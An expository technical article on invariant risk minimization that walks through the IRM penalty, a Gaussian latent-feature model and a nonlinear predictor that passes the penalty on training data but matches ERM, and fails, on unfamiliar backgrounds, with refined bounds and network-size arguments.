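# Nonlinear predictors that pass invariance penalties in training and fail on unfamiliar inputs

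## What invariant risk minimization asks of a predictor

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a machine learning method for training predictors that should still work when the data change. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed it as an alternative to the ordinary procedure, empirical risk minimization (ERM), which pools all the training data and looks for the predictor with the lowest average loss. IRM separates the data by source and looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every source. The hope is that a relation that holds across several countries or years will also hold in the next one. Theorems support this hope for linear predictors, given enough sources. For nonlinear predictors, *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) constructed one that very nearly passes IRM's test in training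 but behaves almost exactly like an ERM predictor on sufficiently unfamiliar data.

The standard example is a classifier that tells cows from camels in photographs. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. Background colour is easy to compute and usually predicts the correct label, so a predictor that relies on it has a low training error but labels a cow on a beach as a camel. A network can make this mistake even with zero training error. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) describes how it can reach zero by applying the colour rule to most images and memorizing the few cows on sand.

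A small regression from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how strong the pull is. Let $X_1$ be a cause of $Y$ and $X_2$ an effect of it:

$$X_1 \sim \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad Y = X_1 + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2),\qquad X_2 = Y + \mathcal N(0,1).$$

The best prediction from $X_1$ alone is $Y = X_1$, whatever $\sigma^2$ is. The best prediction from both variables puts weight $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$, which is 0.91 when $\sigma^2 = 10$ and 0.95 when $\sigma^2 = 20$. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, adding $X_2$ cuts the mean squared error from 10 to 0.91, so any procedure that only minimizes training error will use $X_2$. But the weight depends on the source, and the prediction becomes useless in a new source where something else sets $X_2$.

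### The constraint and the penalty

An environment is one labelled source of data, with its own joint distribution of inputs $X^e$ and labels $Y^e$. The risk $R^e$ of a predictor is its average loss in environment $e$. IRM splits the predictor into a featurizer $\Phi$, which maps inputs to features, and a classifier $w$, a usually simple function that turns features into a prediction (the literature uses the word "classifier" even for regression). The problem is then

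$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every training environment } e.$$

Invariant risk minimization minimizes the same sum of risks as ERM, but adds the constraint that, for fixed features, a single classifier $w$ must be optimal in every environment. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90% in another's, while the camels' backgrounds stay the same. The odds of "cow" given a green background then differ between the countries, and so does the best classifier. Background colour therefore violates the constraint, while the animal's shape satisfies it. A featurizer that maps every image to zero also satisfies it, since all linear classifiers on top of it perform equally well, so the risk term has to rule it out.

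Each constraint contains an optimization problem of its own, which makes the whole hard to solve. In practice people replace the constraint with a penalty. Rosenfeld and colleagues write the classifier as a vector $\beta$ and the number of training environments as $E$:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,\beta}\ \frac1E\sum_{e}\Big(R^e(\Phi,\beta)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{\beta}R^e(\Phi,\beta)\big\|_2^2\Big).$$

The gradient is taken with respect to the classifier only, with the features held fixed. For a linear classifier with squared or logistic loss, the risk is convex in $\beta$, so a zero gradient in environment $e$ means that no other $\beta$ has lower risk there on these features. The penalty is a sum of squares, so it is zero only when this holds in every environment. An infinite $\lambda$ restores the constraint, but a finite $\lambda$ allows a small penalty in exchange for lower risk.

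The squared gradient is smooth at the solution Arjovsky and colleagues wanted for the regression above. They also tried penalizing the distance between $\beta$ and each environment's own best classifier, but found that this distance jumps exactly at that solution. If the featurizer shrinks $X_2$ to a tiny multiple of itself, each environment's best classifier needs a huge coefficient to compensate, right up to the point where the multiple is zero.

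The gradient also has a property on which much of what follows depends. For logistic loss, with $\sigma(\cdot)$ here the logistic function, it is

$$\nabla_\beta R^e = \mathbb E_e\big[(\sigma(\beta^\top\Phi(x))-\mathbf 1\{y=1\})\,\Phi(x)\big],$$

an average over the environment's own distribution. A badly wrong prediction on inputs that the environment almost never produces hardly moves it.

### A classifier with one number

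IRMv1, the version that Arjovsky and colleagues recommended for use, shrinks the classifier to a single number and fixes that number at 1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \Big(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|^2\Big).$$

The featurizer now outputs the prediction itself. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) briefly explains the scaling ambiguity that justifies this. Doubling the features and halving $w$ leaves the predictor unchanged, so any solution with a nonzero $w$ has an equivalent one with $w = 1$. This $w$ is not trained, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), an application to text classification, describes it as a dummy variable used to evaluate the penalty, whose gradients flow into the real network. In effect, the penalty measures whether multiplying all the predictions by a common factor slightly above or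 below 1 would lower the risk in some environment.

That is a weaker test than the original one. For squared loss it comes down to a single equation per environment, $\mathbb E_e[\Phi(\Phi - Y)] = 0$. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, show how much this lets through, with an input of two bits. The label is $\pm1$. The bit $X_1$ disagrees with it 10% of the time everywhere; the bit $X_2$ disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other and 90% at test. These are the approximate squared losses (with the customary factor of one half):

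| Predictor | Training, 20% | Training, 25% | Test, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM, unrestricted classifier | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM, one-number classifier | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The predictor in the last row outputs 0.96 when both bits are 1 and 0.29 when only $X_1$ is, so it uses $X_2$. It satisfies the equation exactly in both training environments, yet does worse than ERM at test. More environments of this kind would not help, because the equation for a fixed predictor is linear in the error rate of $X_2$. A predictor that satisfies it at two rates therefore satisfies it at all of them, including the 90% at which this one fails. The problem would have shown up with an unrestricted classifier, because the expected label given both bits differs between the environments. The construction of Rosenfeld and colleagues does not rely on this loophole, because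 their penalty uses the gradient for every coefficient of $\beta$.

### Where the constraint applies

Even the full constraint has a limited reach. For squared loss and cross-entropy, the best unrestricted classifier is the expected label given the features. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the constraint is then equivalent to

$$\mathbb E[Y^e\mid\Phi(X^e)=h]=\mathbb E[Y^{e'}\mid\Phi(X^{e'})=h]$$

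for every pair of environments and every feature value $h$ that lies in the support of both. The support of a distribution is the region where it puts its probability (strictly, the smallest closed set with probability one). If only one environment ever produces the value $h$, there is nothing to compare, and the classifier can do there whatever suits that environment. If no training environment produces $h$, any behaviour at all is compatible with the constraint.

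*Invariant Risk Minimization* closes with a dialogue between two students, one of whom remarks that without prior knowledge there is no reason to expect a predictor to generalize outside the combined supports of the training environments. She suggests assuming that the invariant classifier has a simple form, such as a linear one, so that what holds where there are data also holds where there are none. This assumption restricts the classifier $w$ but not the featurizer beneath it, which is typically a deep network and can still behave one way on the training data and another way elsewhere.

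### The Gaussian model

To prove anything about what IRM recovers, one needs a model in which "the invariant features" has a definite meaning. In the model of Rosenfeld and colleagues the label $y$ is 1 with probability $\eta$ and $-1$ otherwise, and two groups of latent features depend on it:

$$z_c\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I),\qquad z_e\sim\mathcal N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I),\qquad x=f(z_c,z_e).$$

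The mean and variance parameters of the invariant features $z_c$ (the animal) are the same in every environment, and so are $\eta$ and $f$. The $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$ (the background) have a mean $\mu_e$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$ that change between environments. The learner observes only $x$. The map $f$ can be arbitrarily complex provided that it is injective, meaning that different latent features never yield the same input, so that some featurizer can undo it. The model also assumes infinitely many samples from each environment, so any failure is due to the objective rather than a shortage of data.

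The optimal invariant predictor recovers $z_c$, drops $z_e$, and applies the best classifier to what remains. A short calculation gives the coefficients. Take the logarithm of the ratio between the Gaussian density for $y=1$ and the one for $y=-1$; the quadratic terms cancel, and the log-odds of the label are

$$\beta_c^\top z_c+\beta_0,\qquad \beta_c=\frac{2\mu_c}{\sigma_c^2},\qquad \beta_0=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}.$$

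Nothing in this calculation depends on the environment, so the risk doesn't either. The same calculation for the environmental features gives the coefficient $2\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$, which does depend on the environment. Within any one environment where $\mu_e$ is not zero, adding $z_e$ with that coefficient lowers the risk, so the optimal invariant predictor is usually a little worse on the training data than a predictor that also uses the environmental features.

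Strictly speaking, a Gaussian has no outside. Its density is positive everywhere, its support is the whole space, and any two environments overlap completely. In many dimensions this is a technicality. Nearly all the probability lies at a distance of about $\sigma_e\sqrt{d_e}$ from the mean, and for any $\epsilon>1$ Rosenfeld and colleagues bound the probability of landing further out than $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\sigma_e\sqrt{d_e}$ by

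$$\exp\{-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\}.$$

With 100 environmental dimensions and $\epsilon=2$, that is about four in a million. For Gaussians, then, "off-support" means a region that has almost no probability under the training environments. The exact constraint still applies there, but the penalty is an average, so such a region contributes almost nothing to it.

### The linear threshold

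When $f$ and $\Phi$ are both linear, the features have the form $Az_c+Bz_e$. Rosenfeld and colleagues find that whether the constraint forces $B$ to be zero depends on whether there are more environments than environmental dimensions.

When $E\le d_e$ and the environmental means are linearly independent, a predictor can satisfy the IRM constraint and still use environmental features. There is a unit vector $p$ and a fixed number $\tilde\mu$ such that $p^\top\mu_e=\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu$ in every training environment. The feature $p^\top z_e$ has mean $\pm\sigma_e^2\tilde\mu$ and variance $\sigma_e^2$, so its best coefficient, twice the mean over the variance, is $2\tilde\mu$ in every training environment. For example, take two environments with means $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ and variance 1. The feature $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ has mean $\pm\sqrt2$ in both, so its best coefficient is $2\sqrt2$ in both.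 Adding this feature to the optimal invariant predictor keeps the constraint satisfied and strictly lowers the risk, because the feature is informative, so IRM selects the predictor that uses it. In a new environment with mean $(-2,0)$, the feature's mean changes sign, and the same coefficient shifts predictions toward the wrong label on average.

If that third environment had been in the training set, the feature would have failed the invariance condition. In general, $p$ has $d_e$ components and each environment imposes one equation on them, so with more than $d_e$ environments (and some non-degeneracy conditions), only $B=0$ remains possible. The optimal invariant predictor is then the solution of the IRM problem. In a simulation with six environmental dimensions, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that under reversed correlations IRM did about as badly as ERM with six or fewer environments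 and much better with more, although training was unstable and needed careful tuning.

The stated threshold of $d_e+1$ environments is one too low when the variances differ. With exactly $d_e+1$ environments, one of the proof's non-degeneracy conditions can never hold, and the conclusion can fail. For example, suppose $d_e=1$, with environmental means 1 and 1.5, variances 1 and 2, $\mu_c=\sigma_c=1$ and balanced labels. The best coefficient on the single feature $(1+\sqrt2)z_c+z_e$ is 1 in both environments, and the resulting predictor errs on 9.6% and 8.1% of inputs, compared with 15.9% for the optimal invariant predictor. The proof needs $d_e+2$ environments unless the variances are equal, in which case $d_e+1$ are enough. The correction hardly matters in practice, because $d_e$ may be in the thousands and there are only a handful of environments.

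Arjovsky and colleagues hoped that the counting argument would still hold when $f$ and $\Phi$ are nonlinear, with each environment removing one degree of freedom from the set of possible featurizers until only the invariant ones remained. They could not prove this and left it for future work. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude from their nonlinear theorem that the intuition is wrong. A nonlinear featurizer can ignore the background near the training data and rely on it everywhere else, which a linear one cannot do because it uses the background in the same way everywhere.

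## A predictor that hides its use of unstable features from the penalty

The featurizer that Rosenfeld and colleagues construct outputs only the animal's features when the background resembles one from the training data. Otherwise, it outputs the features of both the animal and the background. This is the opposite of the desired behavior, because the background is least reliable when it is unfamiliar. However, unfamiliar backgrounds are too rare in training to add much to the penalty.

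### The construction

Each training environment $e$ gets two balls in the space of environmental features. One lies around $\mu_e$, the mean of these features when $y=1$, and the other around $-\mu_e$, their mean when $y=-1$. Both have radius

$$r_e=\sqrt{\epsilon\,\sigma_e^2\,d_e},$$

where $\epsilon>1$ is a number that the designer chooses. The union of all $2E$ balls is the covered region $\mathcal B$. The featurizer is then

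$$\Phi_\epsilon(x)=\begin{cases}(z_c,\;0) & \text{if } z_e\in\mathcal B,\\ (z_c,\;z_e) & \text{if } z_e\notin\mathcal B.\end{cases}$$

Because $f$ is injective, this is a legitimate function of the input.

The classifier on top has the coefficients $\beta_c$ and $\beta_0$ of the optimal invariant predictor, and a further vector $\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ for the environmental features. That vector minimizes the pooled logistic loss of a predictor that sees all of $z_c$ and $z_e$, with $\beta_c$ and $\beta_0$ held at their values. (A linear fit with every coefficient free might move $\beta_c$ as well, so "ERM-optimal" has a slightly restricted meaning here.) The log-odds that come out are

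$$s(x)=\beta_c^\top z_c+\beta_0+\mathbf 1\{z_e\notin\mathcal B\}\,\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}^\top z_e.$$

The predictor uses the same classifier for all inputs, as IRM requires. This classifier always has coefficients for the background, but the featurizer replaces the background with zeros inside the covered region and passes it through outside. IRM allows this because it doesn't restrict the featurizer.

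As a running example, suppose there are 100 environmental dimensions, all variances are 1, and the training means have length 2. The background alone then predicts the label with 97.7% accuracy within any one environment. With $\epsilon=2$, the balls have radius 14.1 and overlap heavily, because their centres are at most 4 apart. The training points lie about 10 from the centre of their own ball, well inside it.

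### Nearly all training points fall inside

The second part of Theorem 6.1 states that this predictor coincides with the optimal invariant predictor on at least a fraction $1-p$ of the training distribution, where $p$ is the Gaussian tail bound quoted earlier,

$$p=\exp\{-d_e\min(\epsilon-1,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\}.$$

To prove it, take a point from environment $e$ with label $y$. Its squared distance from its own centre, $\|z_e-y\mu_e\|^2/\sigma_e^2$, is a sum of $d_e$ squared independent standard normal variables. Such a sum has a chi-square distribution with mean $d_e$, and the point leaves its own ball only if the sum exceeds $\epsilon d_e$. For any $t$ between 0 and 1/4, Markov's inequality applied to the exponential of the sum gives

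$$\mathbb P(\chi^2_{d_e}\ge\epsilon d_e)\;\le\;e^{-t\epsilon d_e}(1-2t)^{-d_e/2}\;\le\;\exp\{d_e\,(2t^2-t(\epsilon-1))\}.$$

When $\epsilon\le2$, setting $t=(\epsilon-1)/4$ makes the right-hand side equal to $\exp\{-d_e(\epsilon-1)^2/8\}$. When $\epsilon>2$, setting $t=1/4$ makes it less than $\exp\{-d_e(\epsilon-1)/8\}$. These two cases give the formula for $p$. The balls of the other environments can only cover more points, so the bound holds in every environment and therefore for the pooled data. Inside the covered region, the log-odds are $\beta_c^\top z_c+\beta_0$, those of the optimal invariant predictor. Outside it, they are those of the ERM-optimal predictor.

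The bound is generous. The exact chi-square probabilities are much smaller:

| $d_e$ | $\epsilon$ | Bound $p$ | Exact probability of leaving the own ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.044 | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 2 | $3.7\times10^{-6}$ | $1.2\times10^{-8}$ |
| 1000 | 1.5 | $2.7\times10^{-14}$ | $1.0\times10^{-22}$ |

The probability that a training point leaves its own ball depends on both $\epsilon$ and $d_e$. In the first row, with 100 dimensions and $\epsilon=1.5$, it is about one in 1,100, so an ordinary data set would contain many such points. For any fixed $\epsilon>1$, though, the probability falls exponentially as dimensions are added. Rosenfeld and colleagues remark that the argument would work for any distribution that concentrates enough around its mean, not only a Gaussian.

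### The penalty is of order $p^2$

The first part of the theorem bounds the squared gradient. In each environment, the gradient is the average product of the prediction error $\sigma(s)-\mathbf 1\{y=1\}$ and the features, so it has one block for $z_e$, one for $z_c$ and one entry for the intercept.

In the environmental block, the features are zero inside the covered region, which leaves only the points outside. The prediction error there is at most 1 in absolute value. The length of the block is therefore at most the probability of being outside times the average length of $z_e$ there, and the question is how far out those points lie. They are mostly just beyond the boundary. Past $\epsilon d_e$ the chi-square density falls at least as fast as an exponential with rate $(\epsilon-1)/(2\epsilon)$, so given that the sum exceeds $\epsilon d_e$, its mean is still below $\epsilon d_e+2\epsilon/(\epsilon-1)$.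 In the running example that is 204, against 200 at the boundary. Hence

$$\|\nabla_{\beta_e}R^e\|^2\;\le\;p^2\Big(\|\mu_e\|+\sigma_e\sqrt{\epsilon d_e+\tfrac{2\epsilon}{\epsilon-1}}\Big)^2.$$

This derivation is a little more direct than the published one, and it gives a better constant when the variances differ. The paper's general version contains the factor $\exp\{2\epsilon\sigma_{\max}^2\}$, where $\sigma_{\max}^2$ is the largest environmental variance. With this factor, a change of units alone can make the bound arbitrarily large. The factor comes from a lemma that substitutes the radius into the standard normal density without first dividing it by $\sigma_e$. After that division, the ratio depends only on $\epsilon$ and the factor disappears.

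The block for $z_c$ needs a different correction, because the paper's argument that it is exactly zero holds only inside the covered region. The argument is that $z_c$ and $z_e$ are independent given the label, so the best coefficients for $z_c$ do not change. It works inside the region because the region is symmetric about the origin, so a point is equally likely to land there under either label, and landing there carries no information about $y$. Outside the region, the predictor adds $\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}^\top z_e$ to the log-odds, and the errors no longer balance in an environment where $\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ isn't the right coefficient. Suppose the labels are balanced and the background is uninformative in one environment. Then the added term is pure noise, which on average pulls the predicted probabilities toward one half, and a larger $\beta_c$ would reduce the loss.

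The missing term is easy to bound, though the calculation is not in the paper. Write $s_c=\beta_c^\top z_c+\beta_0$ for the invariant log-odds. The optimal invariant predictor has zero gradient, so subtracting it changes nothing:

$$\nabla_{\beta_c}R^e=\mathbb E_e\big[(\sigma(s)-\sigma(s_c))\,z_c\big]=\mathbb E_e\big[\mathbf 1\{z_e\notin\mathcal B\}\,(\sigma(s)-\sigma(s_c))\,z_c\big].$$

The difference of two probabilities is at most 1, and given the label, being outside is independent of $z_c$. So the squared length of this block is at most $p^2(\|\mu_c\|^2+d_c\sigma_c^2)$, where $d_c$ is the number of invariant dimensions. The intercept adds at most $p^2$ by the same argument. The whole penalty is then at most $p^2C$, with

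$$C=\max_e\Big(\|\mu_e\|+\sigma_e\sqrt{\epsilon d_e+\tfrac{2\epsilon}{\epsilon-1}}\Big)^2+\|\mu_c\|^2+d_c\sigma_c^2+1.$$

If $d_c\ll d_e$, as is expected, the extra terms are minor and the theorem's conclusion still holds. If the running example has five invariant features with $\|\mu_c\|=\sigma_c=1$, then $C$ is about 272 and the penalty is below $4\times10^{-9}$.

These bounds use no property of $\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}$. They assume only that the prediction error is at most 1 and that the features have moderate length, so the penalty would be about as small for almost any behaviour outside the covered region. ERM's behaviour is of interest because it can lower the risk enough to offset the penalty.

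### When the objective is lower than for the invariant predictor

The construction has a small penalty, but the optimal invariant predictor has a penalty of exactly zero, so an optimizer will favor the construction only if it has lower risk.

The two predictors differ only outside the covered region. Let $m\le p$ be the actual probability that a training point falls there, for simplicity the same in every environment, and let $g$ be the average amount by which using $z_e$ lowers the logistic loss on those points. The construction then has a training risk lower by $mg$, and it pays a penalty of about $\lambda m^2C$ at most. It has the lower objective value whenever

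$$mg>\lambda m^2C,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda<\frac{g}{mC}.$$

The gain is proportional to the probability of being outside the covered region, and the penalty is proportional to the square of that probability, so making the outside rarer favours the construction. If $g=0.1$ in the running example, the threshold for $\lambda$ is about 99 when $m$ is as large as the bound $p$, and at least 31,000 with the exact chi-square probability. With 1,000 dimensions and $\epsilon=1.5$, the threshold is about two billion even when $m$ equals the bound. Raising $\lambda$ does not rule out the whole family, because the designer can respond with a larger $\epsilon$, as long as $g$ stays positive. A larger $\epsilon$ enlarges the covered region, so the bad behaviour begins further from the training data, and it shrinks the advantage in the objective, $mg$, toward zero.

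Rosenfeld and colleagues say that the construction "will often" have lower risk outside the covered region. They do not prove this, and the theorem does not need it, since none of its four parts is about which predictor has the lower objective. In a single environment with an informative background, $g$ is certainly positive because $\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ is then the best coefficient vector, and it is also likely to be positive when the environments are similar.

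But $g$ can be negative, because the coefficients $\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ are fitted to the pooled training data, while the few points outside the balls can come almost entirely from one environment. In one example with 100 dimensions, $\epsilon=2$ and balanced labels, the first environment has its mean at 2 on the first axis and standard deviation 1, and the second has its mean at $-0.5$ on the same axis and standard deviation 1.5. The pooled fit gives the first axis a positive coefficient because the first environment's mean is further from zero. The second environment's balls have radius 21.2 and contain the first environment's balls, so almost every point outside comes from the second environment. The positive coefficient has the wrong sign there, and the construction has higher risk than the optimal invariant predictor.

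The defect is easy to repair. Outside the covered region, a nonlinear featurizer can output one extra feature, equal to the pooled log-odds of the label given both $z_c$ and $z_e$, minus the invariant log-odds. If this feature has a coefficient of 1, the predictor in that region is the unrestricted ERM solution, which has the lowest possible pooled loss at each input. Then $g$ can't be negative, and it is zero only if the environmental features carry no information about the label in the pooled data outside the covered region. The new feature grows at most linearly with $z_e$, so the penalty remains of order $p^2$.

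The threshold for $\lambda$ is also meaningful only if the scale of the features is fixed. Dividing all features by 100 and multiplying all coefficients by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but divides the penalty by 10,000. Without a fixed scale, any predictor, including plain ERM, can therefore have an arbitrarily small penalty. IRMv1 prevents this rescaling by fixing its scalar classifier at 1. Its penalty is the square of the average of prediction error times log-odds. This is zero for the optimal invariant predictor, so only points outside the covered region can make it nonzero for the construction, and it is again of order $p^2$.

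### The exact constraint, and features with a hard limit

The analysis above concerns the penalized objective. Rosenfeld and colleagues studied it because nonlinear features make the best linear classifier, and therefore the solutions of the constrained problem, hard to write down. The constrained problem corresponds to an infinite $\lambda$, and the Gaussian construction does not satisfy its constraint.

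It fails by a tiny margin, but it does fail. Let $\beta_e=2\mu_e/\sigma_e^2$ be the right coefficients for environment $e$. The environmental block of the gradient is the average, over points outside, of

$$\big(\sigma(s_c+\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}^\top z_e)-\sigma(s_c+\beta_e^\top z_e)\big)\,z_e.$$

Multiplying this by $\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}-\beta_e$ gives the average of a product whose two factors always have the same sign, because $\sigma$ is increasing. The average is therefore strictly positive unless the two coefficient vectors are equal. If the environmental features are unstable, the vectors cannot be equal in every environment, so some environment has a nonzero gradient, and an infinite $\lambda$ makes the objective infinite.

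The exact constraint may offer little protection in practice, because nobody can impose it on a finite sample. With $n$ points per environment, sampling noise gives the optimal invariant predictor a squared gradient of order $1/n$, so requiring a gradient of exactly zero would reject that predictor too. Kamath and colleagues call IRM "extremely fragile to sampling" for their own examples. Any practical version of the constraint therefore needs some tolerance, and a tolerance above $p^2C$ admits the construction. In the running example, the optimal invariant predictor's squared gradient from sampling noise is larger than the construction's entire penalty until $n$ passes a hundred million.

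If the environmental features are bounded, the exact constraint does not exclude the constructed predictor, even with infinite data. When each Gaussian is truncated at the edge of its ball, every training point lies in the covered region. The constructed predictor then has the same features, risks and gradients as the optimal invariant predictor on all training data. Its penalty is therefore exactly zero, and it satisfies the constraint even for infinite $\lambda$.

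This version has a weakness that the Gaussian one lacks. There is no longer a gain to weigh against a drawback, so the two predictors tie. Any other coefficients in place of $\beta_{\mathrm{ERM}}$ would tie as well, because they multiply zeros on every training input. The objective therefore does not favour ERM's behaviour over any other outside the covered region. Which of the tied predictors is learned depends on the architecture and the training procedure.

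### A gradual gate instead of a jump

The proof has 100 of the featurizer's numbers jump from zero to their full values at the edge of the covered region, but only for convenience, and a gradual ramp works as well. This matters because the jump looks contrived, and one may doubt that a neural network would ever represent it.

There is ample room for one. Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure*, show that the squared length of a standard Gaussian vector, divided by $d$, has a density of at least a constant times $\sqrt d$ within $1/\sqrt d$ of 1. So a substantial share of the probability sits in a band that narrows as the dimension grows, while the edge of the ball stays at $\epsilon$. Measured as ordinary distances in the running example, training points lie at about $10\pm0.7$ from their centre and the edge is at 14.1. A gate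 can stay closed up to 14.1 and open gradually from there on, say until 17.3, which corresponds to $\epsilon=3$. Define

$$u(z_e)=\min_{c}\frac{\|z_e-c\|^2}{\sigma_c^2\,d_e},\qquad a(z_e)=[u-2]_+-[u-3]_+,$$

where $c$ runs over the $2E$ centres, $\sigma_c^2$ is the variance of the corresponding environment, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative numbers by zero. The gate $a$ is 0 up to $u=2$, rises in a straight line, and is 1 from $u=3$. The smooth featurizer outputs $(z_c,\,a\,z_e)$.

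Both proofs carry over with $\epsilon=2$. The environmental output is zero wherever it was zero before, and elsewhere its length is at most that of $z_e$, so $p$ and the bound on the penalty stay the same. The only change is that the predictor fully matches the ERM-optimal one farther out. In the running example, moving $z_e by one unit changes the output by at most about 8 units, and this bound does not grow with the dimension if the means stay short compared with $\sqrt{d_e}$. Requiring the featurizer to be continuous, or to change at a moderate rate, would therefore not exclude this one.

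It is also not hard to compute. *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2016) proves that a three-layer network whose width is polynomial in the dimension can approximate the function that is 1 inside a ball and 0 outside. The first layer approximates the square of each coordinate, the sum of these squares is the squared distance, and the second layer applies the threshold. Bortolotto and colleagues show explicitly how to approximate the squares with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which compute $[\cdot]_+$ of a linear function, by joining points on the parabola with straight lines. With $K$ segments between 0 and $R$, the result is too large by at most $R^2/(4K^2)$.

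For the gate in 100 dimensions, $R=17.3$ and $K=40$ keep the error in $u$ below 0.05, and starting the ramp at 2.05 instead of 2 absorbs it. This takes about 8,200 units per centre. Finding the smallest of the $2E$ distances takes a few more layers, since $\min(a,b)=a-[a-b]_+$. What remains is to multiply the gate by $z_e$. Safran and Shamir show that a ReLU network can multiply two bounded numbers with a width and depth that grow only with the logarithm of the required precision. A cruder device needs no multiplication at all. For each environmental feature $z_i$, output

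$$[z_i-M(1-a)]_+-[-z_i-M(1-a)]_+,$$

where $M$ is larger than any $|z_i|$ in the covered region. This is 0 when the gate is closed and exactly $z_i$ when it is open.

These counts treat $z_c$ and $z_e$ as the inputs, but the network receives $x$ and has to undo $f$ first. The difficulty of that step depends on $f$, and the model assumes almost nothing about $f$. But the ERM-optimal predictor has to extract the same information, so the gate is the only extra computation.

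Whether such a network needs to be deep depends partly on how sharp the gate's edge is. Safran and Shamir prove that for every ball there are input distributions on which a network with one hidden layer can't approximate the sharp indicator to an error below order $1/d^4$ unless its width is exponential in the dimension. Bortolotto and colleagues prove a similar result for Gaussian inputs and bounded weights, using a function that oscillates rapidly with the squared length of the input. *Depth Separations in Neural Networks* (Safran, Eldan and Shamir, 2019) shows that one hidden layer of polynomial width is enough, for any constant accuracy, when the function depends only on the length of the input and changes at a bounded rate over a ball of fixed radius. After rescaling, a gradual gate for a single ball is such a function. Constant accuracy would still let a little of $z_e$ through inside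 the ball, so the penalty would no longer be exponentially small, but a further layer that sets small outputs to zero removes this remainder.

There is also some evidence that networks can learn such functions. Safran and Shamir trained networks on 500,000 points in 100 dimensions, with lengths spread evenly between 0 and 2, to tell whether a point's length was at most 1. A network with hidden layers of 100 and 20 units learned this quite well, and clearly better than networks with a single hidden layer of up to 800 units. This shows that gradient descent can find a ball in 100 dimensions, but the training set had plenty of labelled points on both sides of the edge. In the IRM problem, almost no training points lie outside the covered region, so the data provide almost no signal for learning the gate.

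### Why the training sample does not tell the two predictors apart

The argument so far assumed infinite data. With $n$ training points, the probability that at least one falls outside the covered region is at most $np$. If none does, the construction and the optimal invariant predictor give the same features and the same predictions on the entire sample. Any quantity that depends only on those features and predictions is then the same for both, including the risk, the penalty, and the accuracy on held-out data from the same environments.

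A reasonable chance of seeing a difference requires at least about $1/p$ points, which is exponential in the number of environmental dimensions. Based on the exact probabilities, an even chance of drawing one point outside its own ball requires 59 million points with 100 dimensions and $\epsilon=2$, and more than $10^{21}$ with 1,000 dimensions and $\epsilon=1.5$. In a talk on the paper, Rosenfeld and colleagues said that with a polynomial number of samples the two are "totally indistinguishable".

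This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the objective often favours the construction. The advantage $mg$ comes entirely from points outside the covered region, so a sample without such points shows no advantage. On any data set of realistic size, the Gaussian version therefore behaves like the one with a hard limit, and the two predictors score equally on the objective. The threshold for $\lambda$ applies to the objective with infinite data. In practice, the construction remains possible because the data do not rule it out.

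The sample-size argument applies to points drawn from the training environments. Someone who can choose the inputs needs only a few to distinguish the construction from the optimal invariant predictor. Two images of the same animal against very different backgrounds, neither close to the training data, will usually get different predictions from the construction and the same prediction from the optimal invariant predictor. But when $f$ is unknown, changing the background without changing the animal requires some knowledge of the latent features, so it is hard to know which inputs to try.

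## What the hidden predictor does on new environments

Parts 3 and 4 of Theorem 6.1 concern a test environment whose backgrounds are far from those in training, so its inputs are unfamiliar without anyone having to design them. Part 3 gives a distance beyond which the construction makes the same predictions as ERM on nearly all test points. Part 4 adds a condition under which those predictions are almost always wrong.

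### How far away the new environment has to be

Let $\mu'$ be the mean of the environmental features in the test environment when $y=1$, and $\sigma'^2$ their variance. Part 3 assumes that for some $\delta>0$ and every training environment $e$,

$$\|\mu'-\mu_e\|\ \text{ and }\ \|\mu'+\mu_e\|\ \ge\ (\sqrt\epsilon+\delta)\,\sigma_e\sqrt{d_e}.$$

The balls have radius $\sqrt\epsilon\,\sigma_e\sqrt{d_e}$, so the test mean has to clear each of them by $\delta\sigma_e\sqrt{d_e}$. Test points with label $-1$ scatter around $-\mu'$, which clears the balls by the same margin because the covered region is symmetric about the origin. With all variances equal to 1, the theorem concludes that the construction agrees with the ERM-optimal predictor on all but a fraction $q$ of the test points, where

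$$q=\frac{2E}{\sqrt\pi\,\delta}\,e^{-\delta^2}.$$

For each ball, the proof places a tangent plane between the ball and the test mean. The ball lies behind the plane, so the probability that a test point lands in the ball is at most the probability that it crosses the plane. This second probability depends only on how far a Gaussian sample falls from its mean in one direction. Summing these bounds over the $2E$ balls gives $q$.

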